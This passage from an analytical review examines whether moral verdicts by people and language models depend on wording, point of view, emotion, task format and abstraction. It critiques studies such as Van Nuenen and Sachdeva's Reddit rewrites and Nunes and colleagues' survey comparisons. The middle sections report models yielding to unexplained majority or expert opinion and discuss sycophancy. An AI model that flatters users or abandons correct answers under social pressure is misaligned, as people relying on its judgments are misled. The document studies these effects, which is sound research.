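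In a second study, 221 new participants rated how right or wrong each option was under each wording. The more the generous option outscored the selfish one under a given wording, the more often people in the first study had chosen the generous option. Capraro and Vanzo conclude that the words changed people's choices by changing their moral judgments. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because one group rated the options and another chose between them, and there were only six wordings to compare.

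The result is a problem for economic theories in which people care only about who gets how much, because the amounts never changed. It is less clear that participants broke the invariance principle. Participants read that 50 cents were "available", but not whose they were. In the lexical database that Capraro and Vanzo used to select their words, "steal" means to take something "without the owner's consent". A participant who read "steal" could have concluded that the money already belonged to the other person. Capraro and Vanzo leave open how the words affect moral judgment, but suggest a sense of ownership as one possibility.

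Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt this explanation. Capraro and Vanzo cite two studies that found more generosity when the other person started with all or half of the money and the decider could take it. Several other studies that compared giving with taking found no such difference. If telling people who holds the money doesn't reliably change their generosity, a hint of ownership in one verb may not be enough to double it.

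### When emotion is evidence

Feelings in a story can also be evidence, and remorse is the clearest case. If Tom knows that he let Maria down, he may be less likely to do it again, which gives a judge a reason to blame him less. Saim and Jiang's human raters may have been more lenient towards remorseful narrators for this reason.

But remorse can also count against Tom. Someone who broke the promise because he had to drive an injured neighbour to hospital might regret that Maria had to manage alone, but he would have little reason to feel remorse. If the story doesn't say why Tom stayed away, his remorse suggests that he had no good excuse. The timing also matters, because remorse on Sunday suggests that he has thought about what he did, while remorse on the way to the stadium suggests that he knew it was wrong and went anyway.

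The question put to the judge also matters. Tom's remorse the next day can reduce the blame he deserves without making his going to the match any more acceptable. A large effect of later remorse is therefore harder to defend when the judge is asked only whether the act was acceptable than when the judge is asked what sort of person Tom is.

The additive formula fits this view poorly, because a judge who treats remorse as evidence should not add the same amount to every case. Remorse should make little difference if the story already says that Tom apologised and offered to help the following weekend, and more if the story leaves his attitude unclear. An interaction between emotion and content would then be a sign of good judgment, even though it counts against separability.

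Other people's feelings, such as Maria's tears or a witness's anger, can also be informative, but they can mislead. Maria may have been crying about leaving her old home, and the witness may have disliked Tom for years. Remorse is easy to fake in writing, which matters when a language model's only account comes from the person who wants a favourable verdict.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors in tests of models

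If emotion and wording matter morally only in some cases, a good test must check whether a model can tell which cases those are. Julia Haas and colleagues call for such tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model could perform well by imitating the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* explains.

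Haas's co-author Joshua May, a philosopher who had argued that framing has only small effects on human moral judgment, described the proposal to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The researchers want each test question to have a range of features that an experimenter can swap, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should respond to the first kind and ignore the second. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine as part of planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The researchers also want to vary the wording and format of the questions and to use unfamiliar cases that a model could not have memorised, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.

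The proposal requires somebody to sort the features in advance, which is difficult because their relevance depends on the rest of the case. The day of the week doesn't normally matter to a lie, but it does if Tom went to the match on Saturday, the day he had promised to Maria. Haas and colleagues call the general problem moral multidimensionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the dependence of moral competence on many interacting considerations, some of them non-moral or morally irrelevant.

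Thick terms are especially hard to sort. If one version says that Tom "betrayed" Maria and another says that he "went to the match", the first may contain extra information about his attitude. It may also point out a moral feature that the model would otherwise have to find itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that highlight moral features in this way. They score models on whether they identify the relevant features and notice missing information. A model that condemns Tom only when the text includes "betrayed" may have overlooked the importance of the promise in the neutral version. Its verdict would then vary with the wording because it is bad at finding moral features, not because of leaked information or hostility.

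### A test of the implied-information defence

Anyone who defends a changed verdict by pointing to implied information should be willing to state that information outright in every version and check whether the wording still changes the verdict. If "dumped" lowers Tom's rating because it implies that he didn't care, it should have no further effect once both the neutral and the hostile versions say whether he cared.

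The judge in the earlier calculation would pass this test. Her ratings would look like this:

*Invented ratings for a judge who uses the wording only as evidence of Tom's attitude*

| What the story says about Tom's attitude | Neutral wording | Hostile wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| He was sorry that Maria had to manage alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| He did not care that Maria had to manage alone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

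A judge who reacts to the hostile verb itself would still show a gap in the last two rows. If the gap shrank from 0.8 to 0.3, the implied attitude would account for only part of the effect. The version in which Tom was sorry is needed because a story that makes him look as bad as possible could push every rating to the bottom of the scale, and the gap would then disappear whatever the judge was reacting to.

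The experimenter should decide what information to add before she sees any verdicts. She could ask one group of readers what each version implies about Tom, then add their answers to the stories she gives the judges. If she decides afterwards, a defender of the view could explain every remaining gap by suggesting another hidden implication, and no result could count against the view. The judges may also distrust a narrator who calls Tom's behaviour "dumping" and then reports that he was sorry, so she would need to check that they believe the added sentence.

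McDowell's followers might object that no neutral sentence can capture what "betrayed" conveys. The experimenter could then state in every version that Tom's act was a betrayal, and vary only the rest of the wording. She could also tell the judges that a coin toss decided whether the description used "dumped her" or "went to the match". The choice of phrase would not be evidence about Tom, so a judge who had used it only as evidence would stop responding to it.

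The dictator game allows a similar check. Capraro and Vanzo's instructions already state the payoffs, but a new version could add that the 50 cents belong to neither participant until the choice is made. If "steal" still produced about twice as much generosity as "take", an inference about ownership could not explain the difference.

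## The view that models judge the telling along with the case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that a current language model's verdict depends jointly on the events, the narrative form and the structure of the task. Their claim is about how models behave, and it leaves open whether a good judge should ignore the wording of a case or learn from it. Narrative form includes whether the story is told in the first or the third person. Task structure is the way the experimenter asks for a verdict, including the labels on offer and whether the model must give its reasons first. If they are right, anyone reporting GPT-4.1's verdict on Tom also needs to report who told the story and how the experimenter asked for the verdict.

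### Eleven ways to retell a quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, dated January to March 2025, because the models were less likely to have been trained on such recent posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models judged the rewrites: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek V3, and Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba. Gemini did not judge them, since models may favour text they wrote themselves. The four models made 129,156 judgments of the rewrites.

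Three rewrites were surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two were the point-of-view rewrites without the forum's idiom, one in the first person and one in the third person that called the poster "the main person". The other six added a persuasive line, three to make the narrator look worse and three to make the narrator look better.

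*Percentage of verdicts that changed category, from van Nuenen and Sachdeva*

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive lines | Any disagreement in three runs on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

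Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have about as much effect as noise, while point-of-view rewrites have much more. The conclusion about point-of-view rewrites holds for every model, but the one about surface edits does not hold for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed almost twice as often after surface edits as they would from noise alone, even by a generous estimate of the noise. Some of the edits may have removed relevant details. In one case, Gemini deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

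Across all eleven rewrites, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them. Two different models agreed on about 71 per cent of posts, so switching models changed the verdict slightly more often than a point-of-view rewrite did.

### Why undecided cases flip most

Verdicts that didn't single anyone out were the least stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 54.0 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts flipped, 50.6 per cent of "all at fault", 29.8 per cent of those against the narrator alone and 8.9 per cent of those against the other party alone. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's overall flip rate of 12.4 per cent. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6 per cent of the originals, so even if all the others had flipped at only 29.8 per cent, the overall rate would be about 18 per cent. The order of the categories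 is probably more reliable than the figures.

An obvious explanation is that the considerations on each side nearly balance in these cases, so a slight push is enough to tip the verdict. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 200 posts and asked each model for 15 verdicts on the same text. They measured indecision by normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and there are five possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, and a split of 8 to 7 gives 0.43. According to the fitted curves, rewriting changes 15 to 25 per cent of verdicts when the entropy is 0.05, and 35 to 55 per cent when it is 0.4.

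Chance alone would produce much of this pattern, because the analysis compares each rewrite with a single run on the original. If a model's verdicts are split between two options with an entropy of 0.4, it gives one of them about 65 per cent of the time. Two runs on identical text will then disagree about 46 per cent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), which is in the middle of the predicted range. At an entropy of 0.05, two identical runs would disagree only about 3 per cent of the time, so a flip rate of 15 to 25 per cent is far above chance. High-entropy cases do flip most, but cases where the model's verdict had seemed settled are better evidence that wording matters.

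### What the point-of-view rewrites changed

One third-person rewrite in the appendix is about a gaming chair. In the original post, the poster had dated a man for about seven months, and he gave the poster his old chair "cuz I needed one". After they broke up, "he said keep the chair". In the rewrite, the main person dated "their partner", who gave them an old gaming chair and told them to keep it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict.

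The appendix gives only fragments of the two versions, but they differ in more than grammatical person. The quoted part of the rewrite doesn't mention the break-up. If the rest doesn't either, readers no longer learn that the man gave up the chair at a time when he might have asked for it back, which could matter in a dispute over who owns it. The rewrite also drops the slang, because Gemini was told to use "clear and neutral language", so a rewrite of this kind changes the tone as well as the point of view.

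The first-person rewrites are even harder to interpret, because the original posts were already in the first person. In one example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Yet 21.3 per cent of verdicts changed after first-person rewrites, compared with 27.3 per cent after third-person ones.

The prompt also changed. For the original posts, it asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's acronyms as answers. For the rewrites, it introduced the text as an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". The figure of 24.3 per cent therefore combines the effects of rewriting the posts and changing the prompt. To separate these effects, the model would also have to judge the original posts with the new prompt.

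Even changing only the grammatical person from first to third can suggest a different source, because a third-person account reads like a neutral observer's report rather than Tom's own defence. An experimenter could check for this by stating in both versions that the account comes from Tom and seeing whether the grammatical person still affects the model's judgment.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible, how prominent people's intentions are and how distant the events feel. In their audit of 100 rewrites, one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. The reviewers' rate of agreement implies that they overlapped on only one rewrite, so at least one of them noticed an unintended change in 26 of the 100.

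The direction of the verdict changes helps show whether models can separate a case from how it is told. After point-of-view rewrites, 1,852 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. If the rewrites added a fixed amount of blame to every narrator, the changes beyond noise should all go in one direction. Changes in both directions suggest but do not establish that the effect depends on the case, which would be an interaction.

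But a uniform effect of another kind could also shift verdicts both for and against the narrator. After these rewrites, verdicts blaming only one party became rarer, and verdicts blaming everyone or no one became more common. If the new wording made a model less willing to single anyone out, to the same degree in every case, some verdicts against the other party would become "all at fault", which blames the narrator too, and some verdicts against the narrator would become "no one at fault", which clears them. Separate ratings of how much blame each party deserves would show which explanation is right. The study is good evidence against invariance but does not settle the question of separability.

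### When self-defence backfires

Lines meant to make the narrator look worse generally did. The most effective line reported other people's disapproval ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") and shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Lines meant to help the narrator were less reliable. When the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 1.9 points.

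In one post, the narrator's girlfriend often became anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator tried to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. After Gemini replaced the closing question of whether the narrator was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the models blamed the narrator, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the behaviour "paternalistic".

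Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspect. If so, sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, does not fully explain the judgments. However, the edit also removed material, because Gemini was instructed to replace any sentence that conflicted with the new one. It cut a question that expressed doubt from the account by the tea drinker's partner, and the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up" from another narrator's account. Regret over an outburst gives a judge a reason for leniency, so the models may have reacted to the missing regret rather than to the self-defence. The experiment can't distinguish the two. It would help to add the defiant line while keeping the regret, or to remove the regret and add nothing.

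### Asking for the verdict in another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text fixed and changed how they asked for the verdict. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In one variation, it had to explain first. In another, the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to tell a model how to behave. In a third, they sent the post without any instructions.

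On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5 per cent. In a larger sample of 1,200 texts, most of them rewrites, the structured formats agreed with one another only 67.6 per cent of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied, and they call this dependence on the task's structure "moral scaffolding".

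The comparison with the effects of rewriting isn't quite fair, though. The format tests used equal numbers of texts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's first verdict. Verdicts against the other party, the most stable kind, therefore made up a quarter of the sample, compared with more than half of the full collection. Any change would produce more flips in the sample as a result.

When the models received no instructions, 55 per cent of verdicts changed, but another model, GPT-4.1-mini, had to sort their free-form answers into the five categories. On a validation sample, it agreed with one human annotator 47.5 per cent of the time and with the other 55.9 per cent, while the two humans agreed with each other 67.8 per cent of the time. Sorting errors could therefore account for many of the apparent changes. Whether an answer blamed the narrator is a safer measure, since the classifier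 and the humans agreed much better on that. Without instructions, 775 answers moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 100 moved the other way. A model that condemns someone when asked for a label may well offer only support and advice when that person tells it about their day.

Reasoning for longer did little to make verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8 per cent of the time, and 69.2 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length first. The figure for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was 61.3 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for V3. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines the effects of labels and option order on more recent models.

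### Do newer models still react to the point of view?

All four models in the main study date from 2024 or 2025. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. Its experiment gave models posts from the same forum, once as the poster wrote them and once in a neutral third-person version. The models answered in free text, with no labels to compare between versions, and another model judged which answer put more blame on the poster. Each pair of answers scored 1 if the third-person version drew more blame, 0 if it drew less and ½ if there was no difference. An average above 0.5 means that a model blames the poster less when it reads the poster's own words.

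GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025, scored 0.56. If u is the share of cases in which the third-person version drew more blame, and d the share in which it drew less, the score is

0.5 + (u − d)/2.

A score of 0.56 therefore means that u exceeds d by 12 percentage points. A score of 0.50 means only that changes in the two directions cancel out. The result is good evidence that these three newer models do not systematically favour the person telling the story, but it doesn't show how often their verdicts change. Isley and colleagues also used only posts whose top-ranked comment blamed the poster, so their sample provides little evidence about disputes in which readers sided with the poster.

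They did find that an instruction about tone could affect the verdict. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, which means engaging with the other person's view while still being free to disagree, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores barely changed when the models first wrote an answer and then revised its tone while keeping their original judgment. So at least these two models could change the tone of a verdict without changing its substance, provided they reached the verdict first.

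Tests that use a single answer may also miss effects that build up over a conversation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on romantic advice and found modest differences between original and flipped perspectives in the first reply and larger ones in follow-up replies. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 answers to first-person accounts of ambiguous situations and in 7 of 36 answers to third-person accounts, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

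*ABHBench* (2026) avoids one weakness of the Reddit experiment by keeping the scenario and choice labels the same in both versions. Switching from first to third person still changed models' decisions about whether to shoot. However, the first-person version cast the model as the android making the decision. A model may have reasons to hold itself to a different standard than it applies to others, so this result does not carry over directly to a model that judges Tom.

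Some judgments hardly depend on the source of a story. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models to rate a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models read about it either as a recent event in their own team or as something they had heard about later. On a six-point scale, the second version changed the models' ratings of how much duty motivated the doctor by between −0.06 and +0.07 points. The corresponding difference between two groups of people was −0.34, but those groups also differed in age and in how they were recruited, so the telling may not explain it. Most of the five models are older than those Isley and colleagues tested.

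None of these experiments repeats the flip-rate measurement on everyday quarrels with 2026 models, so the 24.3 per cent figure describes only the four models originally tested.

### Opinions without reasons

Reports of what other people think had some of the clearest effects in the Reddit study. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models follow such opinions selectively. They asked nine models factual and moral questions with two options, then repeated the questions with a note favouring one option. None of the notes gave a reason, but the strongest attributed that choice to leading experts or a near-unanimous majority.

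On factual questions, models switched from a wrong answer to the right one 40.2 per cent of the time when the note was helpful, and abandoned a right answer 31.8 per cent of the time when it was misleading. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow social pressure on moral questions whether or not it improves their answers.

That conclusion depends on the models having some initial grasp of the answers. Before any note appeared, they matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers bear no relation to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" notes both simply contradict the model's answer, and the two rates should be about equal. The score is also suspiciously low, since *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of between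 0.77 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect, for English questions from the same four parts of the same benchmark, ETHICS. The two-option format may have made the questions unclear.

Kim and Flanigan's results are more convincing as evidence of how much an unexplained opinion can sway a model. The effect also varied between models, with misleading notes overturning 68.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct moral answers but only 13.1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised the average rate from 37.1 to 50.7 per cent. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion lowered it to 16.3 per cent, but also made them ignore helpful notes almost as much as misleading ones.

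### Moral vocabulary in six languages

If models judge a case partly by how it is told, words with moral associations might sway their verdicts, perhaps differently in different languages. Farid and colleagues looked for this in 264,897 decisions by open-weight models, which anyone can download. The current version of their 2025 paper includes newer models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models judged whether acts were permissible in cases translated into Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Farid and colleagues used a dictionary to score the words in each case for their association with the moral concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then used regression to estimate how each score predicted the verdict.

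In English, Russian and Chinese, words associated with care and fairness predicted that a model would call an act permissible, while words associated with the other three concerns predicted the opposite. Other languages had different patterns. In Hindi, loyalty words strongly predicted a verdict of "permissible" (coefficient +1.15), and in Spanish, fairness words predicted the opposite (−0.58).

These associations do not show that the words changed any verdicts. A story full of loyalty words usually describes different events from one full of care words, and the models may have responded to the events. Comparing languages helps with this problem, because the translated cases describe roughly the same events. But Farid and colleagues also translated the dictionary, and a word that signals loyalty in English may have a translation with other everyday uses in Hindi, so some of the difference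 between languages could come from the scoring.

A direct test would take one case, such as Tom's broken promise, and add or remove loyalty words in English and Hindi while keeping the events the same. Even if the words pushed verdicts in opposite directions in the two languages, content might still be separable from presentation within each language. That would depend on whether the words had the same effect when Tom went to the match as when he drove to the hospital.

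## Do concrete, abstract and philosophical versions get different verdicts?

A person can believe that breaking promises is wrong and still excuse Tom for breaking one, because most moral rules have exceptions. So people who judge a rule and a case differently are not always making a mistake. Testing the effect of abstraction alone takes an abstract question and a concrete one that require the same answer. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe devised such a pair, though they asked about moral responsibility rather than right and wrong.

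### Responsibility when everything has a cause

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked students at the University of Utah to imagine a Universe A in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. For example, if John decides to have French fries for lunch in Universe A, he had to make that decision, given the past. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

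Each student then answered one question about Universe A. The abstract question was whether a person there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 14 per cent said yes. The concrete question was about Bill, who wants to be with his secretary. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children. Of the students asked whether Bill was fully morally responsible, 72 per cent said yes.

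Bill lives in Universe A, so anyone who holds him responsible should also accept that a person in Universe A can be responsible. If the two groups of students were alike, at least 58 per cent (72 minus 14) would have contradicted themselves had they answered both questions.

That figure is probably too high. Nichols and Knobe worried that students might lose track of which universe Bill was in, so they also tried a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family to death, and asked whether it was possible that he was fully responsible. 50 per cent said yes. This question is closer to the abstract one, since both ask what is possible, and it reduces the gap to 36 points. It should also have drawn more yes answers than the original question, because anyone who thinks Bill is fully responsible must also think it possible that he is. The share fell instead, which suggests that some readers of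 the longer story had forgotten about Universe A.

### Abstraction or horror?

A man who murders his family arouses strong feelings, and a question about "a person" does not. The comparison therefore varies emotion along with abstraction. Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was responsible for the gap, and they ran a second experiment in which every question was concrete. Some students read about a man who rapes a stranger and others about a man who cheats on his taxes, "as he has done many times in the past" in both cases. Nichols and Knobe report these results:

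*Percentage who said that the man could be fully morally responsible*

| | Universe B (decisions not fully caused) | Universe A (everything fully caused) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapist | 95 | 64 |
| Tax cheat | 89 | 23 |

In Universe A, the figure was 23 per cent for the tax cheat and 14 per cent for the abstract question. If the students in the two experiments were similar, asking about a concrete but dull crime added about 9 points, and making the crime shocking added another 41. On these figures, emotion caused most of the apparent effect of abstraction.

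The choice of crime made a difference of only 6 points in Universe B, much less than in Universe A, partly because 89 per cent leaves little room to rise. That limit has less effect on odds, the number of yes answers for each no. The shocking crime multiplied the odds of a yes by about 2.3 in Universe B and by about 6 in Universe A, which suggests a real interaction between the crime and the causal facts.

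However, rape and tax fraud also differ in moral content, since only rape has a victim who suffers terribly. The experiment holds abstraction constant but varies emotion by changing the act, so it cannot show how emotion would affect verdicts on a single act.

It may be hard to make a case concrete without also making it more emotional. Nichols and Knobe describe a game in which players who had cooperated could penalise an anonymous player who had not. Some set the penalty before drawing the other player's number from an envelope, and others set it afterwards. Those who drew first chose harsher penalties and reported more anger, even though they learned nothing about the person from the number. Knowing that a particular individual had been selected seems to have been enough to produce the difference.

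### Which answer should people trust?

Nichols and Knobe lean towards treating the reaction to Bill as an error. On this account, people have a theory that nobody in Universe A is fully responsible, but strong emotion stops them from applying it. Nichols and Knobe also consider that people may normally use emotion to assign responsibility, in which case the abstract answer would express a theory that people hold but seldom use. Emotion might even be irrelevant, if people judge individuals through an unconscious process that can't use their general beliefs.

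The first account supports the abstract answer, at least as a guide to what people really think, and the second supports the concrete one. When Nichols and Knobe told another group of students about the conflict and asked which judgment to keep, about half kept the judgment that Bill was responsible and half kept the general principle.

Other results count against the emotional explanation. In a scenario from an earlier study by Nahmias, Morris, Nadelhoffer and Turner, a supercomputer predicts with certainty, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank. 83 per cent of participants still blamed him for the robbery. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that people gave similar answers about responsibility when the predicted act was saving a child from a burning building or going jogging, and outrage can't explain those answers.

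It is also odd that the figure is 83 per cent for a bank robber and 23 per cent for a tax cheat. The gap may exist because the two experiments described determinism differently. The supercomputer story emphasises that Jeremy's act is predictable, while the account of Universe A emphasises that each decision had to happen. If so, the wording of the background assumption had a larger effect than either abstraction or emotion did in Nichols and Knobe's experiments.

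In *Moral responsibility and free will*, Feltz and Cova (2014) pooled the research on emotion in such judgments and concluded that beliefs in free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". The 41-point difference between the rapist and the tax cheat is therefore a poor guide to how much emotion usually matters. But if emotion matters little, something else must explain why half the students said Bill could be responsible when so few said anyone could, and concreteness itself is again a possible explanation.

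### Near and distant wrongs

Some psychologists have tried to make people think more abstractly without rewriting the case. They rely on construal level theory, which holds that people think in more general terms about events that are distant in time or involve strangers. An experimenter can describe the same act as happening either tomorrow or next year and compare the verdicts.

The results conflict. In 2008, Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported that people judged wrongs more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. Han Gong and Douglas Medin reported the opposite in 2012. In 2014, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić published four larger replications. Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance had the effect Eyal and colleagues had found, but directly prompting people to think abstractly had the opposite effect, as Gong and Medin had found.

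These experiments do not even establish whether abstraction makes people judge wrongs more or less harshly. They also change how people think rather than what they read, so they are at best indirect evidence about abstract and concrete wording.

### Do models apply the principles they endorse?

In the most-cited comparison of general principles and particular cases in language models, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two surveys psychologists designed for people. Both surveys are based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, such as care and loyalty. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, while in the Moral Foundations Vignettes they rate how wrong particular acts are, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam (Kirgis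 2025, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*).

*Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the Australian research group MINT Lab, summarises the results. The models' answers were about as consistent as people's within each survey, but their answers to one survey were hardly related to their answers to the other. The questionnaire answers explained 1 to 10 per cent of the variation (R²) in the models' vignette ratings, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. Taking square roots gives correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the models and 0.4 to 0.6 for people. Nunes and colleagues called this mismatch moral hypocrisy.

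Both models date from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It is also weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the name suggests, because R² depends on differences between respondents. Among people, those who care more about loyalty tend to score higher on it in both surveys. For a single model, the respondents are repeated runs of the same model, which may differ mainly by chance.

Suppose a model always rates care as more relevant than loyalty and cruelty as worse than disloyalty, but its ratings otherwise vary at random. Its principles and verdicts agree, yet the correlation between them across runs will be close to zero, because a run that rates loyalty slightly higher in one survey is no more likely to do so in the other. We would therefore expect a low R² from a hypocritical model, but also from a consistent one with stable values and a little noise.

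Comparing different models would avoid this problem, since models differ in their values. Kirgis gave the vignettes to 21 models released up to 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a representative sample of Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. OpenAI's models were especially lenient towards disloyalty. If they also rated loyalty as less relevant than other models did, that would be good evidence that models' principles and verdicts are correlated, but Kirgis did not use the questionnaire, so we can't tell from his results.

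Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on recent models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Nunes and colleagues for the gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments.

### One moral question or two?

Even a perfect repeat of the experiment would leave a problem, because respondents rate relevance in the questionnaire and severity in the vignettes. One vignette describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A person who thinks loyalty matters enormously may still think this joke hardly matters.

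The surveys should still be related to some extent. Suppose an act's severity is the importance of the moral concern multiplied by how badly the act violates it. The joke violates loyalty equally badly whoever is judging, so people who consider loyalty more important should rate the joke as worse. People's answers do show a relationship of this kind, but it is modest, and the questionnaire leaves at least 62 per cent of the variation in their vignette ratings unexplained. Models should therefore be compared with people, and a model could fall well short of perfect agreement without being a hypocrite.

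A better test would ask the same question, with the same answer scale, in both the abstract and concrete versions. An experimenter could ask how acceptable it is to break a promise to help someone in order to go on an outing, and then ask the same about Tom and the football match. The ratings might still differ for a reason other than abstraction, because the general version also covers outings that are better excuses than a football match.

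The experimenter could address this by adding more concrete cases. Suppose, with invented numbers on the scale from 1 to 7, that a model rates the general version 4.5, the football match 2.5, a night at the cinema 2.0 and a sister's once-in-a-lifetime concert 4.0. If the general version's score reflected some mixture of these outings, it could not exceed 4.0, so the concrete cases cannot explain the more lenient verdict. The argument works only if they include the most excusable outing that the general version allows, so the experimenter should look hard for it.

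No one appears to have published a test of this kind on language models. It is still an open question whether a recent model judges Tom's story and the matching general description alike, and the remaining studies offer only indirect evidence.

### Blaming a patient without denying treatment

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B's drinking, drug use, smoking or diet may have contributed to the illness. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

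People and models gave almost the same average rating for Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 respectively on a five-point scale. But they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6 per cent chose Patient A, compared with 24.7 per cent of answers from models without extended reasoning and 9.4 per cent from models with it. Most models chose to decide at random.

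Someone who blames Patient B can consistently choose at random if they also think that blame should not decide who gets a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues argue against reading the models' choices as a failure to apply a moral judgment in practice, because the models also said that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour. The models gave this claim an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people gave it 3.9.

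The allocation question came first in the same conversation, so the models might have called the alternative unfair only to justify the choice they had just made. Hosseini and colleagues also asked each question in a separate conversation, and the overall pattern stayed the same. In written reasoning that preceded a random choice, the models usually acknowledged Patient B's responsibility but set it aside for reasons of fairness.

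Each of these questions concerns the same two patients, so the study does not compare levels of abstraction. It does show how easily answers to two different questions can look contradictory. If Hosseini and colleagues had measured only responsibility and allocation, the models' answers on allocation would have seemed to contradict their answers on responsibility. The fairness question revealed the principle that connects the two. Nunes and colleagues asked no such question to connect relevance to severity.

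They also found that models attributed much less "fault" than "responsibility" to Patient B for missing out on the kidney, whereas people's answers differed less between the two words. The two questions used different answer scales and appeared in different versions of the story, so the choice of word may not explain the whole difference. An experimenter who asks about responsibility in an abstract version and fault in a concrete one could still easily mistake this effect for one of abstraction.

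### Finding what matters in a story

An abstract version of a case also makes the judge's task easier, because the writer has already picked out the details that matter. The neutral abstract version of Tom's case contains only a promise, an outing and a friend left to do the work. In a long story about Tom's Saturday, the promise might be one detail among fifty, and a model could overlook it.

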